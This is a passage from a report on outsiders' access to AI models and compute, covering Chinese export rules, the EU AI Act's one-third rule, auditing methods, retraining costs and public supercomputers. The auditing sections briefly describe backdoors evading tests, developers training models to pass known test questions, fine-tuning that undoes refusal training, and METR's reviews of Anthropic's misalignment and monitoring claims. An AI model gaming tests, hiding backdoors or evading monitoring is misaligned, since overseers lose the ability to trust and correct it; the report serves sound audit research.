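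The draft would ban the export of some technologies and require a licence for others. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the licence requirement covers a model's core technology if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Models trained on what China classes as "important data" would also need a licence, and those trained on the more sensitive "core data" would fall under the ban. The computing threshold is about 17 times the amount used for Kimi K2.5, so the size and ranking conditions probably matter more for now. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion weights. The ranking condition is likely to apply to the models that outside groups most want.

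Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. This includes weights that people can download today, such as those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which 荣 ranks among the top ten. A ministry spokesperson said that new open-source releases would instead qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry would in practice grant as soon as a company applied (quoted in 谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Foreigners could also go on using restricted models through apps and other online services.

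On paper, this favours openness. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-linked account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). But the government could refuse a company a licence, or tighten the conditions without writing a new law. In July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

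### American rules and Chinese finances

The United States affects the supply by limiting the chips that Chinese developers can get. Reuters credits these controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies have found ways round them. American officials have since tried to close one of these, the purchase of advanced chips through overseas subsidiaries. Data centres that already have such chips can keep running them, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*

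If Moonshot or Alibaba can't get enough chips, a university outside this dispute, in Tartu or Kampala for example, may get its next free base model later or get a weaker one. A shortage of funding could have the same effect. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to struggle for funding, possibly before the end of 2026, and expected the effects to appear in their models three to nine months later. American groups could also face limits at home on using Chinese models. In July, Trivium China described Washington as moving to restrict the use of these models in the United States just as Beijing was moving to restrict their release abroad.

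### The European one-third rule

A group that changes a model enough can take on legal duties of its own. The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

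Run A used 1.68 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for its model is 5.6 × 10²² FLOP. To find the number of tokens this allows, divide by $6N$:

$$D = \frac{5.6\times10^{22}}{6\times(7\times10^{9})} \approx 1.33\times10^{12}$$

A group could therefore train the model on up to 1.33 trillion tokens, including any replay. That would take about 45,000 GPU-hours and cost $90,000. The yearly update of 6 billion tokens uses 0.15% of the original compute. If the Commission added these updates together, a group would need more than 220 of them to reach the threshold.

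Ordinary adaptation projects are far below the limit. The Estonian run used about 0.3% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 8B, yet it greatly improved the model's Estonian. One weakness of the rule is that a small amount of training can change a model a lot. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission intends to judge significant changes case by case. The Commission says that few modifications would currently meet the criterion and that it wrote the rule mainly for the future.

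The threshold can be much lower if the developer discloses too little about training. When a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For most models the threshold is then a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²². Training the largest version of Swallow, the Japanese adaptation of Llama 2, took about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Meta had disclosed that it trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the original compute can be estimated, and Swallow's training used only 5% of that amount. If nobody had been able to estimate Llama 2's compute, the same training would have exceeded the threshold.

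An ordinary modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties. It must document its changes but not the original model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the new training data. If it releases the result under a free and open-source licence, it can skip the technical documentation but still needs the copyright policy and the summary. PPC Land reports that a developer loses this exemption if it charges for commercial use.

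The duties are heavier for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the AI Act presumes to carry systemic risk. Anyone who modifies one of these models and passes the one-third threshold must notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and report incidents. But a third of 10²⁵ FLOP costs over $5 million at Run A's prices, so these duties affect few academic groups.

A developer can also use its terms to shift the duties to another company. If the terms clearly exclude the EU market and another company still sells a product there that contains the model, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, even if it didn't change the model. It would presumably have to document a training run it knew little about.

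The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The EU amended the act in July 2026, but none of the changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects the one-third rule. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

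### Whether open weights are enough

There is a good case that open weights largely solve the access problem. A group can download a model only months behind the best closed ones and adapt it to a language for a few thousand dollars. Several companies compete to supply such models, and none can take back what it has released. Besiroglu and colleagues list several reasons for companies to keep releasing models, such as free testing by outsiders, recruits who already know the company's tools, and sales of related products. A group that wants a useful Estonian assistant would waste money by pretraining a new model.

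This case is convincing for groups that want to add something to a model, but they can't easily reverse many of the developer's choices, such as the tokenizer, the share of each language and the pages to filter out. The Armenian team could avoid Llama's inefficient tokenizer by choosing Gemma, but then it had to accept Google's other choices. A group that wants a base model trained without synthetic text, or with half its data in African languages, has to find a developer that happened to build one.

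Developers also control when they release models. If companies stopped releasing strong models today while closed ones kept improving at the same pace, a four-month gap between released and closed models would grow to sixteen months within a year. Outside groups could update the last released model with newer facts, but further training probably wouldn't keep it level with new closed models. They could also use models from fully open projects such as Marin, but Marin's Snowball model was already well behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

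The suppliers are unlikely to all stop releasing models suddenly, because they have different motives. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell chips, while Moonshot wants customers abroad. But some of their risks are shared, since Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all depend on the same export regime and face the same American chip controls. Keeping a second Chinese model in reserve therefore protects a group if one company changes its mind, but not if Beijing or Washington changes policy.

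## What outsiders can audit at each level of access

A group that adapts a released model mainly needs to know whether the result works, but an auditor often has to explain why a model behaves as it does. The final weights may not be enough for that. For example, when researchers asked Llama 3.1 about lead in factory workers' blood, it cited older American standards without a caveat. The table shows what an auditor could find out about that answer at each of four levels of access.

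| Access | What the auditor needs | Questions about the lead answer |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | An account with the service | How often does the model cite American standards, and with which wordings? |
| Inspecting the weights | The weights and a few chips | Does the model register which country the user is in? Can a little fine-tuning bring out other standards? |
| Searching the data and checkpoints | The training text and saved copies of the model | How many pages give each country's standard? When did the model start to prefer the American one? |
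| Training altered copies | The data, the code and a lot of chips | Would the model answer differently if it had never read the American pages? |

Outsiders can only query Claude or GPT-6 Astra, unless the company makes an exception. They can query Llama 3.1 and also inspect its weights. With fully open models such as Olmo, they can do all four kinds of work, though they still have to find the chips to train altered copies.

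### Querying a model

Query access is the minimum an auditor needs, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Queries produce evidence about the specific system being audited and are easy to repeat, and the same tests work on models of any design.

Queries can show that a failure exists, but they are much worse at showing that it doesn't. Suppose an auditor sends $n$ randomly chosen questions and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives

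$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 good answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For a service that handles 100 million questions a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. This limit applies only to questions like the ones in the sample.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes further problems. Ordinary test questions often miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much either, because the reasons language models give often don't match how they reached the answer.

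### Inspecting the weights

An auditor who has the weights can search for failures much more efficiently. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and an auditor can also use gradients to find changes to the input that would make a bad answer more likely. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish, so a person typing questions would be unlikely to find them.

The auditor can also fine-tune the model to uncover knowledge and abilities that don't appear in normal use. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. If an ability returns after such brief training, the model probably never lost it.

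A third approach is to study the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might change its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect answers and look for a pattern. With the weights, the auditor can train a classifier to guess from these numbers whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of unbiased answers, though the classifier might also fail because it is a poor one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are still imperfect.

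Companies worry that auditors who have the weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar, sending more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Developers have not always welcomed deeper access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

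### What has changed since 2024

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of leading commercial models generally had to rely on querying the model and reading short documents from the developer. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so anyone with enough chips can inspect the weights of a strong model.

Some companies have also begun to give outside evaluators access. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. In October 2026, Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

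Evaluators inside a company can follow a model through training and talk to the people who build it. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it. The tasks it lists for the consulting firm Accenture are testing models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. None of these requires pretraining an altered copy of a model, and neither did any of the techniques that Casper and colleagues compared in 2024.

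### Why causal questions call for altered copies

An auditor with Llama 3.1's training data might find 5,000 pages that give the American lead standard and 200 that give European ones. That imbalance could explain why the model gives the American figure, but the page counts are also consistent with other explanations. The model might have learned the figure from a few heavily repeated pages, or developed a general tendency to answer as if users were American. Post-training could also have taught it to give a single confident figure.

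They make different predictions about a model that never read the 5,000 pages. If the pages caused the answer, that model should answer differently, and if they didn't, it should answer much as before. The effect of a source $s$ is

$$\Delta_s = \bar{Y}_{\text{full}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without }s}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average score over several training runs that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. The auditor can't get the second average from the finished model. Fine-tuning the model to give European answers would only show that it can learn them.

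An auditor who retrains a model without one source has to decide whether to replace the removed text. Without a replacement, the model trains on less text and may get worse for that reason alone. Adding text from other sources fills the gap, but the result then also includes the effect of the added text. Either choice can be right, depending on what the auditor wants to measure.

### The price of 18 runs

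Suppose an auditor wants to test five sources, such as news, forums, books, code and scientific papers, in a model the size of Run A's. Training five altered versions and one unaltered version for comparison, three times each, takes 18 runs. These would take 2.4 million GPU-hours and, at Run A's price of $270,000 each, cost about $4.9 million. Ai2's 1,024 chips could finish them in a little over three months. One account at Harvard's Kempner Institute, with 96 chips, would need almost three years.

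The repeats are necessary because two models trained on identical data don't get identical scores. If the scores of such models typically vary by $\sigma$, the uncertainty in the difference between two averages of $n$ runs is

$$\text{standard error} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With a $\sigma$ of 1 percentage point and three repeats, this is about 0.8 points. A source would therefore have to change the score by roughly 2 points before the auditor could distinguish its effect from chance. Detecting a half-point effect would take about 32 repeats of each version, or 192 runs, and cost $52 million.

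Removing one source at a time can also miss effects that two sources share. If news sites and forums both repeat the American lead standard, removing either one may change nothing. To test every combination of five sources, the auditor would need 32 versions. At three runs per version, the test would take 96 runs and cost $26 million.

### A study that removed hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of what can be learned from altered copies. It tested whether a model would lack dangerous knowledge if its developer removed the relevant text before pretraining. The researchers filtered out documents on topics related to biological threats and pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, including one on unfiltered data for comparison.

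Each model was about the same size as Run A's but was trained on much less text, about 550 billion tokens. By the cost formula, that is 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about $37,000 per model, roughly a seventh of Run A's cost.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous topics than the unfiltered model and did about as well on unrelated tests. Existing post-training safeguards typically failed after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful text, while the filtered models resisted relearning this knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. However, they could still use the hazardous information when it was included in the prompt.

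Researchers could not have made this comparison by working only on a finished model. It shows that removing text before training has a different effect from teaching a model to withhold what it learned. The test of resistance was fairly small, though. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes only about ten GPU-hours and costs about $20, so a determined attacker with more text could afford to train for much longer.

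### Experiments on small models

The cheapest alternative to altering a large model is to alter small ones and assume the effect carries over. The 18 runs would cost $20,000 at the price of the smallest Olmicro model, about $1,100, and $2.3 million at the price of the largest.

Tests on small models predict fairly well which training data will work better in larger ones. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues at Ai2 trained models on 25 collections of text. In about 80% of pairwise comparisons, the collection that gave the better result in models with 150 million weights also did so at 1 billion. That is useful to a developer choosing between datasets, but an auditor who wants to know what caused a particular behaviour has more reason to worry about the other 20%. Most commercial models are also far larger than 1 billion weights.

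Some effects are almost absent from small models. In *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced EleutherAI's models, Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 training steps, accuracy on some tasks began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data. This happened in models with at least 2.8 billion weights but was largely absent from smaller ones. An auditor who removed a source from a small model's training data could therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that the source doesn't matter.

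### Saved checkpoints

EleutherAI designed Pythia for research on how models learn. The original suite covers eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and EleutherAI trained every size on text in the same order. It published 154 checkpoints for each model, so researchers can reconstruct exactly what text a model had been trained on by each one.

Checkpoints can also reduce the cost of an altered copy. Biderman and colleagues resumed pretraining from checkpoints 93% of the way through, with masculine pronouns in the remaining text changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on standard tests. At Run A's prices, repeating only the last 7% of a run would cost about $19,000, or $340,000 for all 18 runs.

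But this experiment measures the effect of changing text late in training. The model has already been trained on the first 93% of the text, and removing a source from the rest doesn't undo what the model learned from it earlier. An auditor could start from an earlier checkpoint, but repeating more of the training costs more. The developer also has to publish the checkpoints and the order of the data, and few companies do.

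### Tracing an answer to the training text

Ai2's OlmoTrace lets a user search a model's training data for text that matches its answer. The tool finds the longest runs of consecutive tokens in the answer that appear word for word in the data. Because common phrases appear in millions of documents, it keeps the more distinctive matches and shows some of the documents that contain them. A prebuilt index lets it search trillions of tokens in seconds, so using it costs almost nothing compared with a training run.

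If Llama's answer about lead had come from Olmo, OlmoTrace might find a web page with the same sentence. The match would prove that the sentence was in the training data, which could settle a dispute about copyright or privacy, but not that the page caused the answer. The model might have learned the standard from other pages that worded it differently, which the tool would miss. Ai2 warns against treating the matches as causes.

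### Statistical estimates of influence

Influence functions try to estimate what would happen if a document had been missing, without training the model again. They start from the finished weights and calculate how those weights would shift if the document counted slightly less. For a collection of $N$ documents, the estimated change in the error on a question $q$ after removing document $z$ is

$$\Delta L_q \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_q^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L_z$$

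Here $\nabla L_q$ and $\nabla L_z$ are the gradients for the question and the document. If they point in similar directions, training on the document also helped with the question, and removing the document should raise the error on the question. The matrix $H$ describes how the average gradient changes as the weights move, so $H^{-1}$ can be used to estimate how the weights would shift without the document.

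For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, so researchers approximate it. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The most influential documents tended to share ideas with the answer in the larger models, but were more likely to share only words with it in the smaller ones.

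The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error and that removing the document changes the weights only slightly. Pretraining usually stops well before that point, and removing a whole source is a large change. Adding up the estimates for a million documents ignores cases where one document matters only because another is missing. An auditor can check the estimates by retraining small models without the documents, but that still requires altered copies.

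The method can also require a lot of computing. Calculating a gradient for every document in Run A's collection would take about as much computing as Run A itself, because it requires the same forward and backward passes. Researchers therefore usually calculate influence only for a shortlist of documents, and may miss an important one that isn't on it.

### What companies disclose

All of these methods except the small-model experiments require something from the audited model's developer, and most require its data, but companies now disclose less than they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

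Changes in the test may explain part of the fall. The 2025 edition added new criteria, some on how companies acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some established developers also became less open. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Llama's weights are available for download, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

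Companies have scored poorly on data disclosure in every edition. These scores matter more to an auditor than the overall average, because a company can score well overall by describing its safety tests in detail while revealing almost nothing about its training data.

### When only the evaluators see the evidence

METR's work with Anthropic shows how much can depend on information that outsiders don't have. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims it did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

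The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

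METR had much wider access for two reports it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. It also concluded that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers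 at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Other scientists can't offer a different interpretation of evidence they haven't seen, and having 1,000 H100s wouldn't help a university check METR's conclusions.

An earlier review shows why outsiders benefit from independent evidence as well as access. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It found that Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence gathered after the model's release, including its own tests.

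Evaluators may also depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying Accenture to evaluate its models, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Either sum would pay for the 18 runs about 200 times, so lack of money doesn't explain why nobody has done such an experiment on a leading model.

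### Whether auditors need access or computing more

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that scientists outside the companies can't participate fully in discussions of safety standards because they know so much less than the companies do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. If she is right, information is the most useful thing a company could give most auditors.

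The cost of the largest runs supports this view. Eighteen copies of Run B would cost $14.4 billion, more than a third of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. No university or public body is likely to pay that to find out why a model gives a bad answer. But developers already train many smaller models to compare mixtures of data. If a company has removed forum posts from some of these runs, an auditor could learn a lot from the results without paying for any training.

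Those experiments would answer the company's questions, though. A developer usually wants to know which data mixture gives the best overall scores, and may never have tested whether forum posts make medical advice worse. An auditor could ask the developer to run that test, but would depend on its cooperation. Researchers with their own chips and a fully open model can choose the question themselves, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

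Some of their findings apply to the largest models, but others may not. Casper and colleagues describe inputs that researchers designed to attack open models and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. However, the Pythia results and the work by Grosse and colleagues suggest that how models use their training data changes with size. Commercial models also go through much more post-training than most academic ones, which could hide or reverse an effect of the pretraining data.

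An effect that appears in small models and stays steady or grows across several sizes is therefore reasonable evidence about larger ones. Finding no effect in small models is much weaker evidence, particularly for rare facts, which larger models remember better. For an important question, an auditor could establish the pattern in open models and then ask the company for one altered run at a larger size, which would cost $270,000 at Run A's size.

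## Public supercomputers and pooled computing

A university that can't pay for Run A, or an auditor who wants altered copies of a model, can apply for time on a supercomputer that a government has bought. The table shows how long Runs A and B would take on four such machines if one job used every chip. It assumes, as before, that each chip runs at the speed of an H100 at 35% utilisation.

| Machine | Chips | Run A | Run B |
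|---|---|---|---|
| Vista, Texas | 608 | 9 days | 75 years |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 25 hours | 8 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | more than 10,000 | 13 hours | 4 years |
| One planned EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | 80 minutes | 5.5 months |

All three existing machines are big enough for Run A. But applicants don't normally get a whole machine, so what a group can train depends mostly on the rules for dividing computing time.

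### The American programme

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) coordinates it, and companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is making the programme permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

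In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, which supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas will run. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the money pays for coordination, a national portal, training and user support. That should make the existing machines easier to use, but it doesn't add a large new one.

The existing machines are small by the standards of pretraining. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five university systems that together have 1,360 chips of the H100's generation. Vista has the most. Other sites offer older chips.

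An earlier estimate made the programme look bigger. In *The NAIRR Pilot* (2024), Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calculated that the machines behind the programme equalled about 5,000 H100s. But 87.5% of that capacity belonged to Summit, an ageing supercomputer due to close within months, and most of the machines also had other users. The computing time NAIRR had awarded came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full theoretical speed, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ at 35% utilisation. The lower figure is about enough to pretrain Olmo 3 32B once, and NAIRR had divided it among many projects.

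Researchers and teachers at eligible organisations in the United States can apply, and most resources don't require citizenship. Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages and hear back within three months. They must use their computing time within a year and make their results openly available. A newer option gives beginners up to three months on one machine after a review of about two weeks.

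NAIRR sets no upper limit on requests, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so in principle a group could ask for enough time for Run A. However, Dahan and colleagues warn that proposals often fail to show that the team has worked at a similar scale before. A group that wants public computing because it has never been able to afford a large run will struggle to show this. A typical award may also be far too small for Run A, which needs 135,000 hours. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas system to train models of protein interactions, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

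Companies have offered larger amounts. The cloud provider Voltage Park wrote in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it was contributing a million H100-hours, enough to carry out Run A seven times if one project received them all. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025), but only for research on drugs, materials and chip design. By January 2026 the cloud services from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause". Donations like these are useful for a single project, but a university can't plan a series of models around them.

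### The British programme

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is more centralised. Its main machine, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which includes a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The second machine was Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. In October 2026 the government's research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), replaced Dawn on its list with Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine built with AMD.

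UKRI publishes the size of its awards, so they can be compared with the cost of pretraining. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the permanently open scheme for the smallest awards, its *AIRR compute opportunity* describes the call for the largest, and UKRI (2025) describes the middle tier.

| Award | GPU-hours | Period | Chips, if used evenly | Copies of Run A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
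| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 | 0.07 |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 | 0.4–1.1 |
| AI for Science | 200,000–1,000,000 | 6 months | 46–228 | 1.5–7.4 |

Researchers at universities, companies, charities and public bodies can apply for the Gateway and Innovator awards. UKRI provides only computing, so researchers need other funding for staff. Experts score the larger applications, and UKRI then chooses partly at random among those that pass.

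The largest Innovator award would be barely enough for Run A. A group that also had to develop its own training recipe would need about 760,000 GPU-hours, assuming the same ratio of total computing to final-run computing as Olmo 3. Only an AI for Science award is that large, and the call for those awards was limited to materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven discovery. A team that wanted to pretrain a general language model would have had to present the project as work in one of those areas.

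The whole Olmo 3 project took 8.34 million GPU-hours. The AI for Science call had 8 million to distribute among all its winners.

### What the first evaluation found

The British government published its first evaluation of AIRR in November 2026. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that the consultancy London Economics judged the early stages a success. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to innovations or new products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access.

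These answers come only from people who got time on the machines. People whose applications failed, or who never applied because the awards were too small, would presumably be less satisfied.

The evaluators also found that capacity had been sufficient during the period they studied, though demand was starting to strain it. But according to *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*, from the University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, every call for access up to July 2026 had been oversubscribed. Both can be true if the evaluation mainly covers earlier months, or if the evaluators measured how busy the machines were while the university counted applications. Even if capacity was sufficient for projects of the permitted size, it may not have been for larger ones.

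Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects in its first year. Running nonstop, it could have supplied 47.7 million GPU-hours, so the average project got at most about 48,000, roughly a third of Run A's total. The project counts don't show how much of that time went to pretraining, but some certainly did. The University of Bristol mentions British language models that support Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. The Nightingale-AI project is building open medical foundation models from scans, genomes and clinical notes, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing.

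### The twentyfold pledge

In January 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has committed an extra £1 billion. At Isambard-AI's price of about £41,000 per chip, including everything around the chip, that would buy only 24,000 more chips. To reach twenty times Isambard-AI's capacity, each pound would have to buy about 4.3 times as much computing as it did then. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49 each year. At that rate, the necessary improvement would take between three and four years, so the pledge is plausible but leaves little room for delay.

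A machine twenty times the size of Isambard-AI could complete Run B in about five months. But if the computing used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, Run B will be small by 2030. Public machines also fall behind quickly. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI was the world's eleventh most powerful supercomputer in November 2025 and the fifteenth a year later.

### Switzerland and the European Union

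Switzerland's approach differs most from the American one. Its national supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 GH200 chips. The Swiss AI Initiative, which ETH Zurich and EPFL launched in 2023, gave researchers access to millions of GPU-hours on Alps for foundation models. Apertus, the open model described earlier, came out of that initiative.

By the cost formula, the main Apertus run took about 5.1 million GPU-hours, or a little over 5% of what Alps can supply in a year. But the team used up to 4,096 chips at once, nearly 40% of the machine, which left much less for other users during the weeks of the run. Britain's Isambard-AI could also have completed the run, in about 39 days with every chip or 52 days with 4,096, but its published awards are too small for a run of this size.

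The European Union plans to go much further, with AI gigafactories that would each have around 100,000 advanced chips. The European Commission's first plan, in 2025, proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, or about €4 billion per site. A single site would have roughly as much computing as the British programme would after expanding Isambard-AI twentyfold. However, the Commission expects private investors to pay for much of the construction, and they will want paying customers. A gigafactory that rents out most of its chips might do very little for a university that wants to pretrain a model, even if it helps European companies a lot.

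### Why pretraining fits badly on a shared machine

Users of a supercomputer centre usually submit jobs to a queue, specifying how many chips each job needs and for how many hours. A scheduling program starts a job when enough chips are free. On Isambard-AI, a standard job can last at most 24 hours. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Job scheduling* explains that longer jobs occupy chips that other people could be using.

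A pretraining run can work within this limit by saving a checkpoint before the job ends and loading it in the next job, but each new job has to wait for enough chips to come free. Suppose all 5,448 chips are busy with 24-hour jobs that end at evenly spaced times. About 227 chips then come free each hour. A job that needs 256 chips has to wait just over an hour, and the chips reserved for it sit idle for about 35 minutes on average. This idle time wastes computing equal to 2% of what the job will use.

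While a job that needs 4,096 chips waits 18 hours to start, its chips sit idle for nine hours on average. This wastes 37,000 GPU-hours to start a job that will use 98,000. The scheduler can fill some of the gaps with short jobs. A centre can also avoid the problem by reserving the chips for several weeks, but then someone has to decide that one project matters more than everyone else's during that time.

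By contrast, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Resource management*, users should spread their time evenly over a project, and spending a year's allocation in one month "would not be fair to other users". The centre also prioritises quick access to small amounts of computing over keeping every chip busy. Under the even-use rule, a group with the largest Innovator award would run about 34 chips for most of six months to complete Run A. With 256 chips, it could finish in 22 days using the same number of GPU-hours.

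These rules are sensible for a machine with 4,000 users, and the centre accepts larger requests within the limits it sets. A six-month run is also possible, though slow. But UKRI can pause a project for urgent national work, and a slow run is exposed to that risk for longer.

Australian academics are turning to private facilities because AI research has increased demand for supercomputers that were already overstretched, but the private facilities may not suit their needs, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026). Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (2026) reports that an inquiry has heard that Setonix, the country's top machine, may close if the government doesn't replace it. A private provider is a reasonable choice for a single large run, since a customer who pays for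 256 chips can keep them for three weeks. However, the university then needs $270,000 in cash, an expense that public computing was supposed to spare it.

### Joining small clusters together

Another way to get enough chips is to combine machines in different places. *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* (Rao, 2026) tests this on an NSF-funded network that academics can use for free. FABRIC has 173 GPUs, but they are spread over 39 sites in North America and Europe.

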